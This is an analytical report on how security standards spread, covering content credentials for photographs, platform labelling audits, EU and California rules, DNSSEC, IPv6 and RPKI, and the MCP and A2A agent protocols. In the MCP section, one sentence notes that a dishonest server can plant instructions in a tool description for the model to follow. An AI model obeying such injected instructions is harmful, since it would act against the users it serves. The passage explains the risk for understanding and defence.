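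In the system Apple (2026) describes, the photographer turns on a special mode that restarts the camera sensor in a state in which its own software cannot alter the pixels. The sensor signs the raw data with a key that never leaves it. The phone adds two time-stamps from Apple's servers, one from before the picture and one from after, to show when the photographer took it. If the photographer later wants a version that other people can view, the phone sends the signed data to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a service designed so that even Apple cannot see what it processes. The service checks the signature, does only the processing needed for viewing, and signs the resulting reference image. This image still shows what the sensor recorded if the photographer edits the ordinary photograph.

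Apple objects that C2PA systems usually sign a picture only after software has processed it, so an attacker who controls the phone could change the picture before it is signed. Apple also considers the device's own clock too weak to prove when someone took a photograph. Pike's Leica, whose clock was not set, had this weakness.

Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls the system "a serious piece of engineering". Gregory leads WITNESS, a human rights organisation that has worked on trustworthy cameras for more than a decade, and helped write C2PA's analysis of possible harms. The article credits Apple with a very reliable record of what the sensor captured, a way to trust a picture without knowing who took it, and a strong ability to respond if the system fails. Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so outsiders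 cannot tell whether two images came from the same phone. Apple can also revoke the images from a single faulty sensor, which is much more precise than what Nikon had to do.

Developers cited in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that someone could photograph a fake picture on a screen and that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud service. They also questioned whether identity verification was the right use for the system. Gregory notes that Apple has not said whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens.

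Reference Image works only on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and photographers have to turn it on. Photographers tend not to use authentication tools that require an extra step, according to gen-ai.news. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) reports that Apple also restricted the launch in China and the EU.

Apple could build all this on its own because it controls the sensor, the phone and the servers. Publishers and social platforms will still have to pass the result on to readers. They now have a second system to support, and most do not fully support the first.

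### Who pays to keep the record

The photograph of the flooded street must pass through several companies, and those that can most easily break its chain of credentials often have the least to gain from preserving it.

| Step | What the company must do | Main cost | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Sign the picture at capture | Secure hardware, evaluation and certificates | The photographer and agency; the maker gains a selling point |
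| Editing software | Keep the camera's manifest and sign the changes | Development and certificates | The newsroom |
| Publisher's website | Keep or renew the credential on every resized copy | New software and changes by suppliers | The publisher, if readers notice |
| Social platform | Check the credential, renew it and display it | Engineering, screen space and complaints about labels | Readers, the agency and the photographer |
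| Reader's browser or app | Check the credential and explain the result | Development and user support | The reader |

Newsrooms need more than cameras that support content credentials. 小寺 reports that Adobe Premiere supports credentials for video but that specialised news editing programs do not. Broadcasters would also need support in the systems that store, compress and transmit their material. The column recommends that broadcasters audit what their content systems keep, require C2PA support when they buy equipment, and measure how many credentials survive.

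Social platforms can't preserve content credentials just by leaving the metadata alone. When the agency uploads its photograph, the platform makes several smaller copies for different screens. Recompression changes the pixels, so the hash in the agency's manifest no longer matches any of the copies. If the platform attached the old manifest to them, a validator would report tampering.

To keep the chain intact, the platform has to check the original, make each copy, and sign a new manifest that lists the original as an ingredient. The extra data is usually a few kilobytes, but the platform needs its own certificate and has to vouch for what it did to the picture. That is much more work than a web host does to install a certificate for a customer's site.

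Displaying the information can also annoy users. In 2024 Meta labelled real photographs "Made with AI" when their owners had only retouched them, and after complaints it changed the wording to "AI info". A platform that shows nothing avoids these disputes, and few people are likely to leave it because they can't inspect a picture's history.

### What arrived when auditors uploaded AI content

The Washington Post tested eight platforms with a Sora video whose credential included the words "Created using Generative AI". Only YouTube gave any sign that the clip was not real, in a description that viewers had to open. Its notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. The test shows that the chain could fail on all eight platforms, but one clip cannot show how often it failed.

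Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same month, publishing 516 posts of AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled content from its own AI tool but no other AI videos.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC then worked out from the results which kinds of data each platform seemed to read.

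| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | Which generators' content it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | OpenAI and Google, but not Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI and Meta, but not Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's |

LinkedIn read C2PA manifests but not the ordinary metadata that Meta uses, while Instagram appeared to do the reverse. Pinterest read both but could not interpret the more complex manifests that Google writes. LinkedIn and Pinterest therefore each recognised two of the three generators, which would explain why both scored 67%.

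Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms could implement C2PA immediately and "simply need the will to prioritize it". IPTC's analysis suggests that the companies that make generators share the blame, since Google and OpenAI use different versions of the specification and Meta's image tool does not use C2PA at all. IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds of metadata, which would take little effort and require no changes from the platforms.

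The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, was also concerned by reports that Meta labelled only some of the output of its own AI tools. Meta controls both the tools and the platform, so difficulty coordinating with other companies is a poor excuse.

These audits tested a relatively easy case. All the files came from large companies that had promised to mark them, and nobody had tried to remove the marks. Someone who wants to deceive people can use a generator that adds no marks. The audits also measured AI labeling, so they do not show how often a platform preserves a credential from a real camera.

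### Deleting, reading and showing

A platform may label an image as AI-generated and still remove the content credentials that support the label. Companies listed as "supporting" content credentials treat them in three different ways, which leave readers with very different information.

Some platforms delete a photograph's manifest without using it. The published photograph then looks unsigned, and neither the platform's staff nor its readers see what the manifest recorded.

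Other platforms read the manifest during the upload and then drop it. They may turn it into a short label, as YouTube probably did with the Post's video. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Even when a label appears, readers have to trust the platform. If they download the picture and post it elsewhere, the next platform has no manifest to read.

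A few services let people see a file's content credentials. C2PA's guidance gives LinkedIn, YouTube and the US Department of Defense's media library as examples. In 2024, YouTube introduced a "Captured with a camera" notice in the expanded description of videos shot on suitable equipment, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024).

The same company can handle credentials differently from one file to another. C2PA names LinkedIn and YouTube as services that display credentials, yet both removed the credential from the Post's video. Meta and Pinterest had promised labels for images but not for video. A claim that a platform supports the standard therefore means little unless it specifies the file type, the generator and what the reader can open.

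### Watermarks and fingerprints as a repair

C2PA addresses lost metadata with the durable credential, which gives a validator a second way to find the manifest. When the agency signs its photograph, it also stores a copy of the manifest in an online database. It then adds an invisible watermark to the photograph, a pattern of tiny pixel changes that encodes an identification number. If a platform strips the metadata, a validator can read the number from the picture, look up the manifest and show the history again.

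A fingerprint does the same job without altering the picture. Software calculates a short description of how the picture looks and stores it in a database with the manifest. A slightly recompressed copy has a fingerprint close to the original's, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely when one pixel changes. A validator can search the database for the nearest match.

| Method | Survives the loss of metadata? | Main weakness |
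|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest in the file | No | Platforms and ordinary software often remove it |
| Invisible watermark | Usually | Holds little data; attackers can sometimes remove or forge it |
| Fingerprint | Yes, if the database has a match | The match is approximate, so two pictures can be confused |

Microsoft's researchers favour combining the first two. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that a watermark pointing to a securely signed manifest can support a high-confidence result. They consider fingerprints unsuitable for that purpose and expensive at scale, but useful to investigators examining a disputed picture by hand.

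Watermarks have already helped in practice. In July 2026 a fake photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread on social media, and detection tools identified it from an invisible watermark (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, 2026). Apple is adopting SynthID, Google's watermark, to identify AI-altered photographs in iOS 27, so two of the largest makers of phone software will use the same mark (TechTrendsKE, *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27*, 2026).

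The repair reduces the damage when a platform strips the manifest from a file, but somebody still has to check for the watermark. People scrolling past the fake McConnell photograph saw no warning when it began to spread. A platform that doesn't read manifests has to run a detector on every upload instead, which may be more work. Someone must also maintain the manifest databases for as long as the pictures circulate.

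If only the company that made a watermark can detect it, journalists have to rely on that company, but a public detector lets an attacker alter a picture repeatedly until the detector stops finding the mark. In August 2026 Indicator reported finding detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooling all but one of them. Young and colleagues suggest using several watermarks or separate keys before opening detectors to the public.

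### What readers can conclude from a missing credential

C2PA gives rather different advice about media without credentials in two of its documents. In its explainer, it answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust such media, and says it does not want a two-tier system in which unsigned files are always less trusted. In its deployment guidance, it tells organisations to treat files with missing credentials "cautiously".

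In IPTC's July crawl, 99.8% of the images had no credential, so a reader who distrusted every image without one would reject almost every genuine news photograph. Receivers of unsigned email have the same problem, but one of the remedies for email works less well for images. A news agency could declare that it signs every picture, but an unsigned copy on another website would still not be suspicious, because that website may have removed the signature while resizing the picture.

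Partial labelling can mislead people too. If a platform labels a third of AI images, some readers may assume the rest are photographs. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist quoted by IPTC, warns that inconsistent labels could have unexpected effects on trust. Research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage, described in the Post, suggests that labels inform people when they appear, so the danger comes more from incomplete coverage than from labelling itself.

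The World Privacy Forum worries that missing metadata may count against the work of people who cannot or will not sign it. A photographer in a war zone might have good reason to leave out a credential, because it could reveal where the picture came from, or because a certificate tied to one camera could link several pictures to the same person. Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, quotes Apple's view that photographers should not have to give up anonymity to prove an image authentic.

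C2PA replies that its core specification does not identify individuals. A separate extension lets people add their names, and an editor can redact sensitive details before publication. These protections are real, but they depend on how each company designs its product and on whether a photographer under pressure understands the settings. Apple's approach removes more of that burden but makes everyone rely on Apple.

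Critics also say that supporters promise too much. C2PA states in its FAQs that forging a credential would mean breaking modern cryptography, "an infeasible task with today's technology". But Nikon's camera signed a false history without anyone breaking the cryptography, because the flaw was in what the camera would sign.

Young and colleagues are more cautious, even though Microsoft helped found C2PA and one of them, Andrew Jenks, chairs it. They found widespread confusion about what these tools can do. They argue that a conventional offline camera needs secure hardware to produce high-confidence credentials. C2PA supports offline signing, but its newer certificates can at least record how secure the device was.

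Young and colleagues are particularly concerned about "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. Suppose a politician wants to discredit a genuine photograph of a meeting. An aide could change a small patch of the wall with an AI editor and repost the photograph. The new credential would accurately record an AI edit, but a platform might reduce that record to an "AI" label, leading viewers to think the whole meeting was invented. Young and colleagues recommend showing where in the picture an edit took place. They also recommend that platforms show the public only high-confidence results or clearly mark the weaker ones.

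### What the EU and California require

Laws now cover some of the steps that voluntary promises left open. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose that AI made or altered them. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but a compromise EU legislators reached in May gave generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global revenue, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*.

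A voluntary code of practice sets out how generators can comply, but it does not make C2PA a legal requirement. Its first draft, from December 2025, found no single method sufficient and called for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, which is close to what Microsoft's researchers recommend.

Article 50 does not generally require a social platform to preserve or display the marks on users' uploads. Meta, for example, has duties because it provides an image generator, but not simply because somebody posts an OpenAI image on Instagram. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, lists labelling deepfakes among the steps that very large platforms may take to reduce risks. This provision gives regulators some influence over platforms, but is much less specific than an order to keep a credential.

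California's AI Transparency Act originally covered only AI generators, but an amendment signed in October 2025 extended it to platforms and cameras.

| Party | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California's AI Transparency Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| AI generators | Machine-readable marks from 2 August 2026; existing systems by 2 December 2026 | From 2 August 2026, hidden marks, an optional visible label and a free detector, for systems with over a million monthly users |
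| Large platforms | No general duty to keep or show others' marks | From 1 January 2027, detect and show standard provenance data, let users inspect it and not knowingly strip it |
| Cameras and phones | No duty to sign genuine photographs | For devices first produced from 1 January 2028, offer provenance data and embed it by default, where technically feasible |

The platform duty addresses the step that failed in the Post's test. It covers social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. The Post quotes the requirement that they make the information "conspicuously available", so a notice inside a collapsed description may not be enough. Each violation can cost $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation.

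The law leaves several practical questions for regulators or courts to settle. It forbids platforms to knowingly strip data, but only to the extent that preserving it is technically feasible. Recompression makes every platform's copy differ from the signed original, so a platform could attach a new manifest, offer the original record on a separate page, or argue that neither is feasible for some kinds of file. The duty also depends on "widely adopted" specifications, which favours C2PA but leaves room to dispute whether a platform must read every version that generators use.

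The rules for generators may give an early indication of how much the law can achieve. In August, ten days after California began to require free detectors, Indicator published a study that found detectors for fewer than half of the thirteen companies it examined. Some of those companies may not fall under the law, so the study does not measure compliance, but it suggests that working detectors were not yet normal practice.

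Young and colleagues advise lawmakers to tighten requirements only as the methods become ready for wide use. Requiring platforms to show every signal could fill their pages with records that are weakly secured or easy to misread. Waiting also has a drawback, because platforms had been promising for about two years to show this information and were still missing much of it in March 2026. California's requirements will apply to AI generators first, to platforms five months later and to new cameras a year after that. In the meantime, platforms will have to handle marks on AI images while most genuine photographs still arrive without credentials.

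## What the three cases show, and what other standards add

For HTTPS, email authentication and content credentials, engineers published a specification and companies shipped working products well before most users saw any benefit. Adoption then depended largely on who had to pay, who could stop the standard from working along the way, and whether a powerful company put those who didn't adopt it at a disadvantage.

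| | HTTPS | Email authentication (DMARC) | Content credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Site owners at first; later also sponsors and hosting companies | Domain owners, and the mailing lists that had to adapt | Makers of cameras and software, publishers and platforms |
| Who benefits | Visitors and site owners | Domain owners and the people a forger might deceive | Readers, photographers and news agencies |
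| Do early adopters gain alone? | Yes, because browsers already supported it | Partly, where receivers act on the policy | Hardly, until platforms and readers' software take part |
| Who can break the chain | An attacker who intercepts a first, unencrypted request | Mailing lists, forwarders and outside senders | Anyone who resizes or recompresses the file with ordinary software |
| Does a gatekeeper penalise non-compliance? | Yes, browser makers | Yes, the large mailbox providers | No, though laws now cover AI generators and, in California from 2027, large platforms |
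| What exactly brings the penalty | Loading a page without encryption | Missing SPF, DKIM or DMARC, though `p=none` is enough | Under the laws, unmarked AI output and, from 2027, knowingly stripping the data |
| Stage reached | End-to-end adoption for nearly all public pages | Deployment on about half of popular domains, with a strict policy on about half of those | Deployment in some cameras, phones and AI generators |

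A site owner can protect visitors without anyone else's help, but domain owners depend on email receivers, and photographers depend on several other companies. The penalties also differ. A site owner can remove Chrome's warning only by encrypting the connection, while a company can meet Google's DMARC requirement and still be as easy to impersonate as before.

### Five conditions

These differences suggest five conditions under which a standard takes hold:

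1. Adopting the standard, and keeping it working, is cheap and automated.
2. The adopter gains something early, while most others have not adopted.
3. No intermediary can silently undo it.
4. A relying party with market power penalises non-compliance.
5. The penalty attaches to the outcome the standard is meant to produce, and not to a token such as a published record.

If the five conditions are right, low cost and early gains determine whether companies switch a standard on, intermediaries determine whether the benefit reaches users, and penalties determine whether the remaining companies follow. A standard that met all five conditions and still stalled, or one that spread while failing most of them, would be a counterexample.

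The three test cases, IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI, are attempts to improve three basic internet protocols: respectively, the Internet Protocol, the Domain Name System and the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes. Ozment and Schechter recount that a 2003 US government strategy named these three protocols as needing to be secured, so the protocols, at least, were singled out before anyone knew how the upgrades would turn out.

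### DNSSEC, complete since 2005 and still rare

An attacker who forges a DNS answer can send someone who types example.org to the wrong server. DNSSEC lets the owner of example.org sign its DNS records. The operator of .org vouches for the owner's key, and the operators of the DNS root vouch for the .org key. A resolver, the server that looks up names on a user's behalf, can follow this chain and discard forged answers.

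The IETF published a first version of DNSSEC in 1997 and a stable one in 2005. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), from APNIC, the internet address registry for Asia and the Pacific, puts validation, the checking of signatures by resolvers, at 36% in 2025, but only 7% of domains had a complete chain to check. Both the resolver and the domain have to take part, so the share of lookups protected can be smaller than either figure. On Cloudflare's public resolver in September 2026, about 10% of queries asked for DNSSEC data and about 10% concerned signed domains, according to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026*. If the two overlapped only by chance, about 1% of queries would have had both, but only 0.54% counted as validated from end to end.

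DNSSEC fails most of the five conditions. Domain owners have to replace their keys from time to time and pass the new details to the registry, the organisation that runs a domain ending such as .org or .com. If they get the timing wrong, their domain becomes unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* describes this as a maintenance commitment with no end date. Software can automate the updates, because a registry can read a signed request from the domain and update its own records. Registries in Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, among others, already do this. But the registry for .com, which has 159.4 million names, needs approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, before it can do the same. The IETF published guidelines in 2026 that may make this easier.

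The only penalty that a group of gatekeepers has attached to DNSSEC falls on domain owners who adopt it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-085v2* (2025), which passed unopposed, requires certificate authorities to check DNSSEC signatures when a domain has them. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, tells customers that DNSSEC is optional but that the company will refuse a certificate if validation fails. An owner who misconfigures DNSSEC can therefore lose the ability to renew an HTTPS certificate, a risk that owners avoid by not adopting it.

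National domains show that different incentives can increase adoption. *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*, published by the .nl registry SIDN, reports that more than half of Dutch, Swedish, Czech and Norwegian domains were signed, while owners in .com, .net and .org barely used DNSSEC. The registries in all four countries charged registrars, the companies that sell domain names, less for signed domains. Norway offered 10% off the yearly fee for about two years, with one last bonus in 2017, and the share of signed domains held steady afterwards. Ten registrars accounted for 98.4% of Norway's signed domains in 2018, much as a few hosting companies spread HTTPS.

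The comparison is close to a natural experiment because the protocol was the same everywhere, but the registries that offered discounts also trained registrars, and several helped to write the software, so the effect of the discount is hard to separate from the rest. The hosting company TransIP provides better evidence that the discount mattered. When it switched on DNSSEC to earn the Dutch discount, signing also rose in .com and .eu, where it earned no discount.

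SIDN has since paid registrars to add security.txt, a small file that tells researchers where to report a website's security flaws. The share of .nl websites with a valid file rose from under 3% to 12.9% during 2025. That figure does not show whether anyone answers the reports, so such payments can lead to token compliance as easily as penalties can.

### IPv6, half-adopted without a penalty

IPv4 allows about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for every device to have its own. IPv6 allows far more, but a device that uses only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4. A network that adopts IPv6 must therefore keep IPv4 running or translate between the two, and early adopters can reach no more of the internet than they could before.

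IPv6 has grown slowly, though on the five conditions alone it should have stalled early. Ford reports in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* that 50.10% of Google's users reached it over IPv6 on 28 March 2026, the first time the share had passed half. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) estimates the worldwide share at 42%. The two sources mostly agree on individual countries, but APNIC weights each country by its number of internet users. APNIC suggests treating the two figures as the ends of a likely range.

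These figures cover website use, which is only part of the internet. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objects that IPv6 made up only about 10% of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle, where networks connect to one another. Jordi Palet, commenting on APNIC's article, suggests why IPv6's share would be low at exchanges. Large video and content companies use IPv6 heavily but keep copies of their material inside internet providers' networks, so much of their traffic never crosses an exchange.

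The scarcity of IPv4 addresses explains much of IPv6's growth and its unevenness. A new mobile network in a populous country needs millions of addresses and has no old equipment to keep using. APNIC cites Reliance Jio in India as the leading example of a newcomer for which IPv6 was cheaper. Providers that had already invested heavily in IPv4 preferred to get more use out of it, which they could do because many devices can share one IPv4 address. Roughly 30 billion devices now share about 3 billion visible addresses. By Ford's figures, the share of users on IPv6 is 73% in France and 72% in India, but 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt.

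Intermediaries have helped IPv6 spread but also reduced the pressure to complete the transition. Cloudflare can offer a website over IPv6 even if the site's own server supports only IPv4. Internet providers also translate traffic so that their IPv6 customers can reach IPv4-only sites. Because users can connect in both cases, a site that never adopts IPv6 loses few visitors.

### RPKI, where large networks protect small ones

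The internet consists of nearly 80,000 networks, which announce to one another the addresses they can deliver to. A network can announce addresses that belong to someone else, by mistake or on purpose, and draw away traffic meant for them. RPKI (Resource Public Key Infrastructure) lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed record of which network may announce that block. Other networks can then reject any route that contradicts the record.

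Publishing route records is much more common than rejecting routes that contradict them. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) found that in February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes matched a record, 37.7% had no record and 2.0% contradicted one, which makes them "invalid". Only 26.6% of the points from which APNIC tested showed signs of rejecting invalid routes. Publishing a record is easy and carries little risk, whereas a network that starts rejecting routes may cut off its own customers. This gap resembles the one between DMARC records and DMARC enforcement.

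But filtering by a minority does far more good in routing than in email, because most traffic between distant networks passes through a few very large ones. By 2022 nearly all of the largest networks rejected invalid routes. In *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, Madory (2024) estimates that this cut the spread of such routes by half to two-thirds. In April 2024 the US operator Zayo began rejecting invalid routes from its customers too, leaving one network of that rank that did not.

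Small networks get the protection without doing anything. In *RScope*, Li, Xu and colleagues announced their own addresses, published a record that contradicted the announcement, and checked which of 21,827 networks stopped responding. They found 2,942 protected networks, 1,127 of which did the filtering themselves. When Comcast filtered the test route, 94 networks lost it at the same time. The protected share, about 13%, is low compared with Madory's estimate, probably because Madory relied on an archive fed by volunteer networks, which tend to be large, while Li and colleagues included many small ones.

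The penalty applies to the outcome, because a filtering network drops the false route itself. Networks without records face no penalty, since everyone still accepts their routes. A published record therefore works like the secure declarations in Ozment and Schechter's model, and an address holder gains more by publishing one as more large networks filter.

It is less certain that filtering caused the growth in publishing. Madory notes that the share of routes with records rose at a steady rate for four years, with no obvious jump when particular networks began to filter. The largest recent change had a different cause. According to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*, coverage in China rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026 because the national registry published records for the country's main providers.

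### Where the conditions fail to predict the result

| Condition | DNSSEC | IPv6 | RPKI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and automated | Only in some national domains | For some new networks | Publishing yes, filtering less so |
| Early gain | Little | Yes, for networks short of IPv4 addresses | Yes, once large networks filter |
| No silent undoing | No, a resolver can skip the check | Mostly, since translation keeps connections working | Partly, since a provider that does not filter can pass on a false route |
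| Penalty from a powerful relying party | Only for faulty signatures | No | Yes, for contradictory routes |
| Penalty tied to the outcome | No | No penalty | Yes |
| Result | About 7% of domains signed | About 42–50% of users | Over 60% of routes covered; false routes spread much less |

The conditions fit DNSSEC and RPKI well but fit IPv6 badly, since it reached about half of users without any penalty for failing to adopt it. The conditions leave out a pressure that built up by itself as IPv4 grew more expensive. No similar pressure has built up against unsigned photographs or unsigned DNS records, which cost no more to handle than they did ten years ago.

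A penalty was also unnecessary for Dutch and Norwegian domain owners, whose registrars responded to a discount, and for Chinese networks, whose national registry acted for them. SSH spread without one as well. The fourth condition is therefore too narrow. Somebody has to change what adoption is worth to the parties holding back, but a penalty is only one way to do that. A penalty is probably the most practical way when there are millions of these parties and nobody can pay them or act for them.

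### The price of a gatekeeper

A company strong enough to penalise everyone else can also harm them by mistake. By Berezin's count, Google receives the mail for 21.8% of popular domains with mail service and Microsoft for 16.8%, so a change in how either company filters mail affects many domains at once. The share of such domains that ran their own mail servers fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. That decline began years before the 2024 rules for senders, so the rules cannot have caused it, and the older figures come from a somewhat different list of domains. Berezin worries that the remaining independent operators must work in "a world tuned for the big two". Sean Kamath, who runs the small family mail servers mentioned earlier, reports that Google usually marks their messages as spam.

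Routing has a similar problem. Internet Society Pulse's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* traces more than 96% of invalid routes to misconfigurations, so filtering mostly penalises operators who made a mistake. Attackers can also exploit filtering. In January 2024 an intruder logged in to Orange España's account at its address registry with the leaked password "ripeadmin" and altered the company's records. Networks that filtered invalid routes then rejected Orange's genuine ones, and one of these remained visible to fewer than 20% of the networks Madory observed.

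Gatekeepers can hold a standard back too. ARIN, the address registry for North America, requires networks to accept a long legal agreement before they use its records, because it fears lawsuits. Some networks refuse, so records published through ARIN protect their owners slightly less. Ozment and Schechter describe an early suspicion that VeriSign, which ran .com, would be slow to adopt DNSSEC because it also sold certificates that the standard might replace. They doubted that this conflict of interest would delay VeriSign, since basic certificates had already become cheap.

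### When waiting is sensible

Some of the delay was prudent. In 2006 the DNSSEC standard still let anyone list every name in a signed domain, and signing all 40 million names in .com would probably have needed more memory than VeriSign's servers had. Engineers were working on both problems, and a registry that waited for the fixes lost little because attackers had easier targets than the DNS. Caution is also reasonable for networks that don't yet filter routes. APNIC advises them to first monitor invalid routes without blocking them, then block some, and finally block all.

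A harder objection is that some standards stall because they are not worth adopting, as Geoff Huston argues of DNSSEC in APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024). If a forged DNS answer sends a browser to an impostor, the impostor cannot present a valid certificate for the site's name, so HTTPS stops the connection. DNSSEC therefore adds little for someone visiting a secure website. Registries and resolver operators bear much of its cost, while the browser usually cannot tell whether anyone checked the signatures. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple have the engineers to sign their most heavily used domains but leave them unsigned.

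Lewis (2024), in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?*, agrees that the economics are unfavourable but suspects that the design also hinders adoption. Others think the protection is still needed. Certificate authorities look up DNS records to decide who controls a domain, so an attacker who forges the answer might obtain a genuine certificate. The CA/Browser Forum's rule addresses this risk, but only for signed domains. Huston's argument is therefore strong for ordinary browsing but weaker for the systems that browsing depends on. Neither a low adoption rate nor the five conditions can settle whether more adoption would be good.

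### Six cases and the benefit of hindsight

A standard can meet or fail each of the five conditions, which gives 32 possible combinations. Six standards are too few to show which conditions matter or whether some work only together. The conditions were also drawn from HTTPS, email authentication and content credentials, so it proves little that those three fit them well. Terms such as "cheap" and "early" are loose enough that someone who knows the result could adjust a score to match it.

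In 2006 Ozment and Schechter expected government mandates for some users, subsidised software and bundling to be enough for "widespread adoption of DNSSEC by those who would benefit from it", though they left open how quickly. Twenty years later, 7% of domains have it. The subsidies paid for writing the software but did not remove the work of managing keys. One proposed bundle was a signed DNS record that would make browsers use only HTTPS with a site, but HSTS later did much the same job without DNSSEC. Their model did not allow for a rival that solved the problem with less work.

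California's rules for platforms will be a fairer test, because nobody yet knows the result and the penalty is tied closely to what readers receive. If the conditions are right, a 2028 repeat of the Washington Post's upload test should find credentials that readers can open on most of the platforms the law covers. If it finds only short labels, or a link that readers can't find, then platforms can comply in name only even when the penalty is aimed at the outcome.

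## Protocols that connect AI agents to tools and to each other

The protocols that connect AI agents already offer a test of the five conditions. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, such as searching a database or sending an email, so it needs connections to other software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. In April 2025 Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents hand work to one another. Rival companies soon supported both protocols, but they have been slower to agree on who may use a tool, how an agent proves whom it works for, and what record it leaves.

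### One request for the weather

Suppose someone asks an AI application about the weather in New York. A component inside the application, the client, talks to a server, which is a program that offers tools. In the example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, the request goes as follows:

1. The client sends the message `tools/list`. The server replies with its tools, including `get_weather`, which has a one-line description in English and needs a location.
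2. The language model reads the list, picks `get_weather` and fills in "New York".
3. The client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the location.
4. The server replies that it is 72°F and partly cloudy, and the model uses this to write its answer.

The model learns about the tool by reading its description, so no programmer has to prepare the application for this particular weather service. Relying on the description also creates an unusual risk, because a dishonest server can put instructions in it that the model may then follow (Padilla, 2026, *Exposed by Design*).

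An MCP server can run on the user's own computer, where outsiders can't reach it, or a company can run it as a service on the internet. MCP began mainly as a way to connect local tools, and most of the security problems involve remote servers.

A2A connects one agent to another. An agent publishes an "agent card" that describes its skills and how to reach it. A second agent reads the card, sends a task, and receives progress reports and an answer. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes how the data company Eon uses both MCP and A2A. An MCP server returns rows of data for the caller to interpret, while an A2A agent decides which tables to combine and what a term such as "active customer" means.

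### From two companies to one foundation

Building on a competitor's protocol is risky because the competitor could later change it to suit its own products. Anthropic reduced this risk by making MCP open source, and OpenAI and Google announced support in spring 2025. In December 2025, MCP moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after widely used open-source software.

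Google gave up control of A2A sooner. According to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), it donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation on 23 June 2025, less than three months after announcing it. IBM merged a competing protocol into A2A that August. The first stable version followed in March 2026, and in August 2026 A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) argues that A2A's supporters, who include direct competitors, would not stay together if one of them were in charge.

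Rivals first adopted MCP while Anthropic still owned it, so neutral ownership cannot explain that decision, though it may help keep them using the protocol. In November 2025, before Anthropic gave up ownership, developers were already downloading MCP's software kits more than 90 million times a month.

### Servers listed, reachable and in use

The largest counts of MCP servers come from directories. The directory MCP Servers advertises more than 9,800. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than 10,000 connectors for Claude. Padilla cites a study of 67,057 registry entries in which the researchers never contacted a live server. An entry may describe software to install locally, a service that has shut down, or an unfinished project.

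Far fewer servers answer over the internet. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines and sent each one the opening message of an MCP session. Valid replies came from 7,973 addresses, and a manual check of 100 of these found only one that was not an MCP server. Censys, a company that scans the internet, had found more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints by May 2026, so the total depends on how strictly a survey defines a server. These scans cannot detect servers inside company networks or on people's own computers.

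Many public servers are also short-lived. Padilla confirmed 464 of them in one scan in July 2026, and three days later 41.6% had disappeared.

Evidence of use comes mostly from companies that handle the requests. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that by August, ChatGPT users' tool calls over MCP had reached 98 times their January level. The email service Resend passed a million calls a month around the same time. Without the January level, the ChatGPT figure shows growth but not volume. A single question can also produce several calls, for example to a calendar, a mailbox and a folder of documents.

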